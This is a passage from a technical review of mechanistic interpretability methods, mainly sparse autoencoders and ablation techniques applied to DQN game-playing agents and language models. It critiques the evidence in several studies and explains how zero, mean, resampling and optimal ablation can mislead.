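Suppose an SAE has one entry for each of the three features at 120° to each other in the earlier code, with $b = 0$ and $k = 1$. The encoder's scores are then the same three readings as before. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 2, the rule keeps its score of 2, and the decoder reconstructs the layer's activity exactly. If feature 2 is also active, with a value of 1, the rule keeps only feature 1's score, which is now 1.5, and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0) instead of (1.5, 0.87). Here $k$ is too small for the two active features, and feature 2 is missing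 from the reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that SAEs on language models fail to separate the underlying features when the number of active entries is wrong.

A researcher labels an SAE feature in the same way as a neuron, by looking at the frames where it is most active. To ablate the feature, the researcher subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the layer's activity. In a DQN's last hidden layer, this changes each Q-value by

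$$-f_i\,(w_a \cdot d_i)$$

Another way to remove a feature is to feed the network the decoder's output without it. This also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the right comparison is with the full reconstruction, not the original activity.

SAE training uses only the layer's activity, not what later layers do with it. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature's effect on the output is therefore an independent check on its label. They want the effect to make sense given when the feature is active, and the features together to account for much of what the layer does.

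### Ms. Pacman agents and their dead features

DuPlessie trained 24 DQNs for 20,000 games each. They were small, with fewer than 880,000 weights, and chose an action on every fifth frame. Ms. Pacman is deterministic, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, DuPlessie added random actions during training and made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time. The trained agents' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. Each agent then played another 20,000 games, with the repeated actions but not the random ones, to provide data for its own SAE.

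A feature is dead if it never activates. DuPlessie checked 2,500 games for each agent and found that about 70–85% of the 2,048 features were dead. Earlier work on language models had found up to 10–50%, including features that were almost never active. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, there were fewer live features than the 512 neurons in the layer.

The agents with the fewest and the most live features tended to score badly. A quadratic curve explained about a third of the variance in score ($R^2 = 0.332$, or 0.268 adjusted for the number of terms, with $p = 0.0146$). DuPlessie suggests that the SAEs may in some sense be finding the "true" number of features that the game requires.

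This is a lot to infer from 24 points. The $p$-value compares the curve with no relationship, so it does not test whether the curve fits better than a straight line. Each DQN also had only one SAE. If a second SAE trained on the same DQN gave a very different live count, much of the horizontal spread in the plot would be noise from SAE training. The count also depends on the researcher's choices, including $k$ and the dictionary size.

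Features can die for reasons unrelated to the game, too. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no dead features in an SAE on the language model GPT-2, but 72% in one with identical settings on the protein model AlphaFold3. They trace most of the difference to the ratio of the activity's average to its typical variation, $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$. This is the ratio that Norton called the offset, and a large offset leaves new SAE features dead for the same reason as new neurons. The top-k rule adds a second cause, because the features that point most strongly along the layer's average activity win the competition on every input. Simon and colleagues derive an approximate share of features that are dead before training begins:

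$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ is the number of features, and $C$ is about 4.26 when the researcher checks 100,000 inputs. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of death rates with a Spearman correlation of 0.89.

With DuPlessie's settings, $k = 50$ and $n = 2{,}048$, so $t_k$ is 1.97. An offset of about 3 would leave 70% of the features dead at the start, and an offset of about 4.6 would leave 85% dead. These offsets are not extreme compared with those Norton measured in Breakout and Pong, although Norton measured the output of untrained convolutional layers. Some offset is certain, because a ReLU layer's average activity cannot be zero unless all its neurons are dead.

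This explanation is untested for DQNs. Simon and colleagues studied language, vision, protein and genomic models, and DuPlessie does not report the offset. Training can also revive dead features as the SAE's bias moves toward the average activity, although this is very slow when the offset is large. An easy test would be to subtract the average activity before training the SAE. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

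A few layers still had dead features even after the average was subtracted, because most of the variance was in a small number of directions and few features could win the competition to be active. The same may be true of DQNs, since Kumar and colleagues found low effective ranks in agents that played badly. Few live features might therefore accompany a low score because both reflect a collapsed layer, regardless of how many concepts the game has. That would not explain why the agents with the most live features also did badly.

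### How sparse the live features are

Each frame activates exactly 50 features, so the fewer live features there are, the more often each is active on average. If 80% of the features are dead, about 410 remain, and the average live feature is active on 50/410, or 12%, of frames. DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than about 10% of inputs unlikely to be interpretable.

Individual features can be active much more or less often than the average. If 25 features were active on every frame, the other 385 would share the remaining 25 places and average 6.5%. DuPlessie's plot of the frequencies for one SAE shows some very dense features and many in the moderate range. Features that are always active take up places without distinguishing one state from another, and an SAE with many of them is less sparse than its settings suggest.

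The top-k rule may also barely constrain the features in a layer of low rank. If the layer's activity spans only 50 dimensions, 50 features that are active on every frame can reconstruct it perfectly, given a suitable bias. Those features could be almost any mixture of the underlying quantities, because the loss would not favour features with a single meaning. Training might not find this solution, but a good reconstruction would not rule it out. How much $k = 50$ constrains the features therefore depends on the rank of each DQN's layer, which DuPlessie does not report.

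These counts are not evidence of superposition either. DuPlessie assumes, citing work on toy models, that the DQN's features do not line up with its neurons and are often in superposition. But a layer with 512 dimensions can hold 410 linearly independent directions, and then a weighted sum of the neurons recovers each feature's value exactly. The counts do not rule out superposition, because the features could still be crowded into a small part of the layer, and the autoencoder could have missed some features because of its dead entries.

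### Features 748 and 63

DuPlessie examined several features by hand and judged a feature interpretable if the states that activated it had something in common and its effect on the actions suited those states. Most features that activated moderately often met this standard, but a large minority did not. The paper describes two features in detail.

Feature 748 is active on 7.97% of frames, and most active when the player is leaving the bottom-right corner after collecting the power-up there. Ablating it raised the DQN's value estimates for moves down or to the right and lowered them for various moves up or to the left. DuPlessie considers this an excellent example of an interpretable feature, since the player has already collected many of the points available to the right.

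The label fits the strongest activations, but the feature is active on about one frame in 13, and the player can collect that power-up only once per maze. So many of the feature's weaker activations are probably on other kinds of frame. A broader label, such as "better to go up or left", might fit as well. Showing frames from the whole range of activity would help choose between the two labels.

Feature 63 is active on only 0.56% of frames, in two kinds of situation. In the more common one, the player is heading towards the power-up in the top-right corner, and DuPlessie reports that the feature favours moving up and to the right. In the other, the player has a chance to eat a ghost, and the feature favours moving right, disfavours moving left and weakly disfavours moving up. DuPlessie treats the two meanings as a failure of the SAE, and finds the failure puzzling because the dictionary had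 many dead entries that could have represented one of the meanings.

However, training cannot use dead entries as spare capacity for new meanings. A feature that never activates contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder weights receive no training signal. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by periodically resetting dead entries to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. DuPlessie does not describe a similar step.

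The reported effects of feature 63 raise another problem. According to the formula above, ablating a feature in the last hidden layer changes the nine Q-values by $-f_i(w_a \cdot d_i)$. Only $f_i$ depends on the state, so the changes can be larger in one state than another, but their proportions must stay the same. The feature therefore cannot raise the value of moving up in one state and lower it in another. A ReLU on the output layer could hide a change but not reverse it.

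So something else must produce the two patterns. Perhaps the SAE reads the earlier of the two dense layers, or another feature replaces the ablated one when the top-k rule runs again. The effects might also be action preferences on some other scale, such as probabilities, where the change for one action depends on the other actions' values. DuPlessie doesn't say how the effects were calculated. If the SAE does read the last hidden layer, feature 63 has two kinds of input but only one direct effect, which presumably favours moving right. The DQN may have merged the two situations because they call for similar Q-values, in which case the SAE has described the layer correctly.

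DuPlessie does not compare the features with single neurons, random directions or features from an untrained DQN. These comparisons matter because removing almost any direction from the last hidden layer raises some Q-values and lowers others, and people can often find a reason why the favoured move is sensible. DuPlessie contrasts the interpretable SAE features with the uninterpretable neurons, but did not inspect the neurons in the same way. The paper also does not report the reconstruction error or the agents' scores when they play with a feature removed. The ablations show that the Q-values depend on these two directions, but not that the agent plays differently without them.

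### Random baselines

Research on language models suggests that the missing comparisons could change the conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained four types of SAE, with matching settings, on artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them came close to only 3. The fourth type, which uses the same top-k rule as DuPlessie's, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in a game, the top-k SAE found 43% and the others found 7–9%. The features they found were almost all common ones.

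They then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. The table compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
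| accuracy of labels written by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Nearly random" is a little misleading, because a direction of length 1 at the 0.8 limit still has a component of length 0.6 set by training, and the encoder could learn too. Learning the directions does help. When they were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. It is more worrying that the labels, which most people find the most convincing part of an SAE, were hardly worse under the restriction. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

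*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores fail to separate trained language models from random ones. The same could easily happen with a DQN. Norton could recover the positions of the ball and both paddles from a weighted sum of the outputs of random convolutional filters. An SAE on an untrained Ms. Pacman network might therefore also have features for "player in the bottom-right corner", because that corner looks different from the others.

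### Stability and benchmarks

If SAE features were the network's own units, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, report in their title that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues noted that the subspaces can be reproducible even when the individual features are not. Bricken and colleagues, however, found similar features in different language models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond a single model. They leave open whether networks are really made of features or features are only a convenient description.

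Choosing the better of two SAEs is also difficult. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. Two tests that ablate groups of features often gave worse scores as training continued, so an untrained SAE could look better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design three times each, and on several tests a different variant scored best in each round. Only 7 of the 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction.

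Some scores, including those for automatic labelling and part of the fact-changing test, were nearly the same each time, but the random baselines show that a repeatable score can still be high for the wrong reason.

### Absorption

The pressure for sparsity can also make an SAE's features misleading. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of features in which one implies the other. For example, a network that represents both "short" and "starts with S" has both features active whenever it reads the word "short". An SAE could use one entry for each feature, or it could include the "starts with S" direction in the "short" entry and leave the "starts with S" entry inactive on that word. The second option gives an equally good reconstruction with one active entry instead of two, so a sparse loss favours it.

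In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, an entry seemed to mean "starts with S" but was inactive on "short". An entry specific to that word was active instead. Its direction overlapped only slightly with that of the "starts with S" entry (a cosine similarity of 0.12), but it was about five times as active as the general entry usually was, which made up for the small overlap. Ablating the word-specific entry sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from this entry, ablating the entry no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

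Ms. Pacman has many such pairs. For example, "leaving the bottom-right corner with a power-up" implies "has a power-up". If feature 748 has absorbed the general property, a separate "power-up" feature could be inactive on the frames where the agent leaves that corner with a power-up. A researcher who ablated the general feature would see the agent still behave as if it had a power-up near the corner, and might wrongly conclude that the power-up doesn't matter there. Because of absorption, a label can also fit nearly all of a feature's activations even though the feature is inactive in many states where the property is present.

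### Circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features

SAEs were meant to improve on neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents *are*" and "the parent *is*". The researchers ranked units of each kind by their estimated effect on this choice and kept the top ones as a circuit. To test a circuit, they replaced the activity of every other unit with its average and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. They also replaced the activity of the circuit itself, which should remove the preference.

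Around 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, which is about as sparse as the circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each block of neurons, after a weighted sum has mixed them. Using the neurons directly after the nonlinearity made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap in size with the SAE circuits. The SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit, while neurons have no such error.

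A DQN's dense layer is in the same position, after a nonlinearity and before a weighted sum, so this result makes its neurons a serious alternative to SAE features. DuPlessie's SAEs typically replace 512 neurons with around 400 live features, which is only a small simplification unless the features are clearly easier to understand. However, the circuit result comes from short template sentences, and since a circuit of 200 neurons is still a joint code, it doesn't show that any one of those neurons has a single function.

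One argument against treating neurons as units of computation in language models may also be weaker for DQNs. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can have several meanings even without superposition, and they attribute this to the loss function. Suppose a single on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely things, A to D, comes next. With cross-entropy, the usual language-model loss, the average loss is about 0.82 if the neuron is on only for A and 0.69 if it is on for both A and B, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. With squared error, the loss is 0.5 in both cases. A DQN learns from squared errors, so in this example its loss would not favour a neuron with two meanings, though neurons can still have several meanings for other reasons.

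### Interventions on image classifiers and robots

The best evidence for sparse decompositions comes from experiments that change what a network does. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on labelled pictures. The autoencoder reconstructed the channels' *contributions*, which are estimates of how much each channel raised or lowered the network's top score, rather than their activity. Each feature it learned is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.

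For the class "black widow", ablating the 2% of channels that mattered most in two of these groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the other classes largely intact. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise little else. Across classes, groups found from contributions were better targets than groups found from activity. The method should be easy to apply to a DQN's last hidden layer, because neuron $i$ contributes exactly $w_{a,i}h_i$ to the value of action $a$, so no estimate is needed. An SAE could be trained on the differences between these contributions for two actions, which determine the choice between them.

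In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied two networks closer to game-playing agents. OpenVLA and π0.5 are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward. But like a DQN, they act in a loop where each action affects the next input. Jin and colleagues measured how often the robot completed its task in simulation.

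They looked for moments when the robot's hand changed course, such as when it grasped or released an object, and grouped similar moments into events. Then they picked the SAE features whose activity changed most distinctively at these events and set them to zero, one at a time. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen live features. Each time, they removed only that feature's contribution and kept the part of the activity that the SAE could not reconstruct. The table shows average success rates.

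| Network and layer | Unchanged | SAE reconstruction only | Event feature at zero | Random live feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 34.8% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action part, layer 0 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action part, layer 5 | 96.4% | 95.8% | 0.8% | 73.0% |

In OpenVLA, zeroing a single event feature lowered success by 19 points on average, while zeroing a random feature had no effect. The size of a feature's activity does not explain this difference, because zeroing the features with the highest average activity lowered success by only 4 or 5 points. The Ms. Pacman study lacks this kind of evidence that behaviour depends more on particular features than on others from the same dictionary.

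The second column of results shows that an SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a network's activity and still lose information the network uses to act. The OpenVLA SAE explained 99.5% of the variance at layer 31, yet replacing the activity with the reconstruction halved the success rate. At layer 16 the SAE explained 99.9%, with only 3.1% of its features live, and the robot never succeeded. Small errors in the activity changed the chosen movements, and the mistakes built up over the episode. DuPlessie writes that the SAEs modelled the DQN's hidden layer extremely well. Only letting the DQN play from the reconstruction would show whether they kept the information it uses to choose actions.

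The results for π0.5 give less support to the idea of separate units. In its vision-language part, no single feature mattered much. In its action part, almost any highly active feature was essential, whether or not it was related to an event. The SAEs for π0.5 also had only as many entries as the layer had dimensions, so they could not have separated more features than dimensions. In both OpenVLA and the action part of π0.5, features selected for one task lowered success on other tasks almost as much as on that task. Jin and colleagues conclude that many of these features take part in movements that the tasks share.

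Multiplying one π0.5 feature by 1.5, instead of turning it off, made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 trials. The feature had been chosen at random rather than by the event ranking.

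## What ablation shows and what it misses

The robot experiments removed an SAE feature by setting it to zero, but zero is only one of the values an experimenter can put in its place. This choice can determine whether a unit looks essential or useless. The three usual methods replace a neuron's activity $h_i(s)$ in state $s$ with

$$0 \;\;\text{(zero)}, \qquad \bar h_i = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[h_i(s')] \;\;\text{(mean)}, \qquad h_i(s') \;\;\text{(resampling)}$$

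where $s'$ is a state drawn at random from a reference set. Zero ablation asks what changes when the neuron is silent. Mean ablation asks what changes when it stops varying with the state, and resampling asks what changes when its activity belongs to some other state.

In a DQN's last hidden layer, each method changes a Q-value by the neuron's outgoing weight times the change in its activity. The table gives the root-mean-square change in the Q-value for a neuron with average activity $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and positive weight $w$, along with its value for two neurons with $w = 0.5$.

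| Method | Typical change in Q | Neuron A: $\mu=10$, $\sigma=1$ | Neuron B: $\mu=2$, $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | $w\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$ | 5.02 | 1.41 |
| mean | $w\sigma$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| resampling | $\sqrt2\,w\sigma$ | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Zero ablation ranks A far above B, while the other two methods rank B above A. Both rankings are correct, because the network depends on A's constant contribution as it does on a bias, but A's activity carries little information about the state. Neuron 54 in Norton's Pong agent may be like A.

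### Values the network never produces

Ablating a neuron can also destroy information that the neuron never carried. Suppose neuron $c$ is at 10 in every state, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + c - 10)$, where $x$ is the ball's height and lies between 0 and 8. The later neuron then outputs $x$. Setting $c$ to zero changes this output to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, which is 0 at every height. The agent may lose track of the ball, and an experimenter might conclude that $c$ encodes the ball's height. Mean ablation replaces $c$ with its average, which is 10, so the later neuron's output stays the same.

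Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use *deletion* for the loss of information about the input. They use *spoofing* for cases where the replacement value inserts information that is false or contradicts the rest of the network. All the damage in this example is spoofing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Zero is at least a natural value for a ReLU neuron that is often off, but not for one that is always on.

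Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacement values on one scale. Take an input $x$ and a partner input $x'$ that differs from it in one respect. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the neuron's two activities and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ the difference between them. Replacing the activity with $v$ is then a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 removes the distinction between the two inputs, and −1 gives the neuron the activity it has on the other input. Suppose a neuron is at 6 when the ball is above the paddle and at 2 when it is below. If the ball is above, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes well past the value for a ball below the paddle. If the ball is below, the same zero is a dose of +2, which exaggerates a correct signal. So zeroing this neuron could harm play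 when the ball is above the paddle but not when it is below, and neither result would show what happens when the information is missing.

Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 in half the states and at 10 in the rest has a mean of 5. Chan and colleagues (2022), whom *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites, argue that replacing activations with either zeros or means takes a network too far from activity that could really occur. Resampling always gives a neuron a value it can take, but that value may be inconsistent with the other neurons' values. One neuron might have its value for a ball at the top of the screen while the others have theirs for a ball at the bottom.

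Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(s),\,M(s)\big)$$

Here $M(s)$ is the network's normal output, $M_a(s)$ its output with the unit fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss between them. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constant replacements, which cannot be below their minimum. Li and Janson tried optimal ablation on the language model GPT-2 small, in a task where it fills in the name of the person who receives something. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. For such a component, at least two-thirds of the loss measured by the usual methods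 therefore came from the replacement value, not from the missing information.

Optimal ablation can instead underestimate a neuron's importance. If "up" is the right action in every state in the reference set, the best constant may favour "up", and a neuron that normally helps choose between "up" and "down" will look unimportant.

### Neurons that matter under one method and not another

Yavuz (2026) shows how completely two methods can disagree in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in language models and measured the effect of intervening on each of the 4,096 subsets of every group. In the first experiment, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. The margin is the difference between the scores of the correct and the wrong option.

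Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the 12 neurons were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But the margin barely moved when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, even though most researchers would accept the zeroing results as good evidence that the group helps to answer questions about capitals. A neuron's activity typically had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from the neuron's average on the other questions. These neurons resemble neuron A, and choosing the group mainly by zero-ablation effect made it likely to contain such neurons.

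They are still relevant despite this result, since the answer depends on their constant activity. A signal that is the same for all ten questions could also mean "this is a two-option question", which resampling among two-option questions cannot reveal. Likewise, resampling a Pong agent's neurons only among states where the ball is approaching would miss a neuron that encodes "ball approaching".

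The two methods sometimes agree. In a second experiment, three models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. In one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing a selected group of neurons lowered the margin by a median of 131% of its original size. Replacing their activity with activity from other questions lowered it by 137%, so the activity of these neurons does depend on the question.

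### Necessity and sufficiency

A unit is necessary for an output if removing it from the working network destroys the output. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the output back in a network where the relevant information is missing. Two small circuits show how far these can come apart. Let $u$ and $v$ each be 1 when some part of the network has detected an enemy:

$$\text{OR} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1), \qquad \text{AND} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$$

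The table starts from $u = v = 1$ and removes inputs by setting them to zero.

| Inputs kept | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| $u$ only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| $v$ only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, removing either input changes nothing and removing both removes everything. The single ablations add up to 0 although the two inputs together supply the whole output, so they understate the role of each. In the AND circuit, removing either input removes everything, so the single ablations add up to 2 for an output of 1 and count it twice. Yavuz measures this mismatch as an interaction,

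$$I(u,v) = \Delta(\{u,v\}) - \Delta(\{u\}) - \Delta(\{v\})$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in output. It is +1 for the OR circuit and −1 for the AND circuit.

Each input is sufficient but unnecessary in an OR circuit, and necessary but insufficient in an AND circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains how this affects two common experiments. *Noising* copies activity from a corrupted input into a normal run, and finds both inputs of an AND circuit but neither input of an OR circuit. *Denoising* copies activity from a normal input into a corrupted run, and finds both inputs of an OR circuit but neither input of an AND circuit. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recommends choosing between them based on the kind of logic the researcher is looking for. Researchers rarely know this beforehand, so running both is safer.

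Another remedy is to average a unit's effect over every order in which the units could be removed. Removing $u$ has an effect of 0 or 1, depending on whether $v$ has already been removed, so each input gets a score of ½ and the scores add up to the correct total. But the scores are the same for both circuits, so they don't show whether a unit is redundant or essential. The exact calculation also requires evaluating every subset of units. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and a DQN's 512 dense neurons have more than $10^{154}$.

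An OR circuit needs a ReLU after its two inputs. It could therefore exist between a DQN's convolutional and dense layers, but not between the last hidden layer and the Q-values, where the effects of zeroing several neurons add exactly. An experimenter who recorded only actions could still see the pattern of an OR circuit there. In the earlier example, two neurons each contributed 3 points to a lead of 4, so zeroing either one would leave the action unchanged, but zeroing both would change it.

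*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) is one of the clearest reports of redundancy. The researchers trained a small supervised network to recognise handwritten digits and removed the 20 neurons of its first hidden layer singly and in pairs. Removing one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the images of one digit that it had still classified correctly after either single removal. They attribute this to redundant representation. But they counted errors, and two neurons could produce this result by separately supporting the same score, without carrying the same information. Removal also sometimes helped. Removing one neuron raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 percentage points, although it lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points.

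Yavuz's two-step questions show how the distance to the threshold matters. Copying the activity of 12 selected neurons from the first-step question into the full question made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) in 28 of 32 cases across the three models. Copying random neurons never did this. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had preferred the correct answer by a margin of less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data, but it makes sense that a narrow lead can be overturned in several ways. Whether a group of neurons is enough to change an agent's action will similarly depend on how close the two highest Q-values were.

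### Compensation by later layers

Later parts of a network can also offset an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar effects in several models, but they were noisy and incomplete, and differed greatly between components.

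Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair is not a reaction to the damage. Suppose neuron A adds 10 to the score for "up", and a later neuron B takes A's activity as input and subtracts 6, for a net contribution of 4. Removing A also removes B's subtraction, so the score falls by 4 instead of 10. B still computes the same function of its input, even though the 6-point difference looks like a repair.

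The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter reduces A's signal gradually. If B switches on in response to damage, its contribution should stay level and then change. If B was opposing A all along, its contribution should change in proportion to the dose:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of a later direction $r$, $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it depends on the earlier signal, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on it. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models judging statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the earlier neurons. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two further doses, with an $R^2$ of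 0.65 to 0.91 across the models.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least within the normal range of activity, although other smooth curves might fit as well. The proportion of opposing directions may not be typical, because the researchers considered only directions whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

In a DQN, the last dense hidden layer feeds directly into the Q-values, so no later neuron can offset an ablation there. But a dense neuron could offset the removal of a convolutional neuron, as B does for A. The drop of 4 would then correctly measure what the network loses without A, but it would be a poor estimate of A's direct contribution.

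### Measuring an agent that keeps playing

An agent's action changes the next state, so an experimenter has to decide how far to follow the consequences of an ablation. These experiments on language models don't require that decision, because the model's answer to one question does not change the next question.

| Measure | Procedure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value change | run the intact and ablated networks on the same recorded states and compare their Q-values | whether any action changes |
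| action agreement | count the recorded states where both networks choose the same action | how much the changed actions cost |
| return | let the ablated agent play whole episodes | which decisions caused the loss |

These measures can conflict in several ways. Removing a neuron with equal weights for all actions can change the Q-values but leaves agreement at 100%. Low agreement can be harmless, for example in Pong while the ball is still far away. High agreement can also hide damage, since an agent that makes 15 decisions a second and agrees with the intact agent 99% of the time still chooses a different action about nine times a minute, and one of those choices may lose a life.

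Return captures all of this, but it mixes the unit's role with the agent's fragility. A changed action can lead to states that the agent rarely met in training, where it may play badly whatever the ablated unit does. The following identity shows how the two combine. Let $V(s)$ be the return that the intact agent would really get from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the return it would get if it took action $a$ once and then played normally. (These are true values, not the network's estimates.) If both agents begin in the same states, the difference in discounted return is

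$$J_{\text{ablated}} - J_{\text{intact}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ablated}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)\right]$$

The total loss is thus a sum over single decisions. Each decision adds what the intact agent would lose by making it once and then carrying on as usual, so every mistake adds a large loss if the intact agent recovers badly. The average is over the states that the *ablated* agent visits. One early mistake can take it to unfamiliar states where it makes many more, and states recorded from the intact agent don't include these later mistakes.

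Fragility alone can greatly reduce an agent's score. Norton's Breakout agent lost over 90% of its score when the game began repeating actions, even though all its neurons were intact.

### Ablation in agents that control movement

Several studies have ablated agents that control robots or simulated bodies. Unlike a DQN, these agents have a network called the *actor* that outputs movements directly, and a separate value estimate used only during training.

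Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a robot that guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They trained the actor five times from scratch and divided its second-to-last layer into 10 groups of neighbouring neurons. They set the weights and biases of one group at a time to zero and recorded how the intended sideways movement and rotation changed on 24 fixed images. The robot did not act on these outputs, so the study measured changes in intended actions, not in return.

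Only a few groups changed the output much when removed, and the direction of a given group's effect was the same for every image. The researchers sorted the 50 groups by their effects and found six clusters, each with members from at least four of the five trained networks. They conclude that functions are clearly localised in the networks, and that each network has regions with the same functions.

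The data support a weaker conclusion. Zeroing a nearly constant signal produces the same shift for every image, and mean ablation might have removed most of that shift. If each group's effect is roughly one sideways shift and one rotation, any set of networks will have some groups that push left and some that push right, so clusters with members from most networks are unsurprising. The order of neurons in a dense layer is also arbitrary, so neighbouring neurons there do not form a region as a patch of brain tissue does.

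In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) let agents act after ablating part of their networks. The actor networks had hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons and learned three simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart, balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart, and swinging up a pendulum with no cart. They zeroed a block of neurons covering 5% to 90% of one layer, moved the block along in steps of 10 neurons, and measured the return each time.

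| Task | Ablating the first layer | Ablating the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| cart: swing up and balance | return falls steadily with the size of the block | return falls sharply even with small blocks |
| pendulum: swing up | return falls steadily with the size of the block | little effect up to a third of the layer |
| cart: balance only | little effect up to half the layer | return falls sharply even with small blocks |

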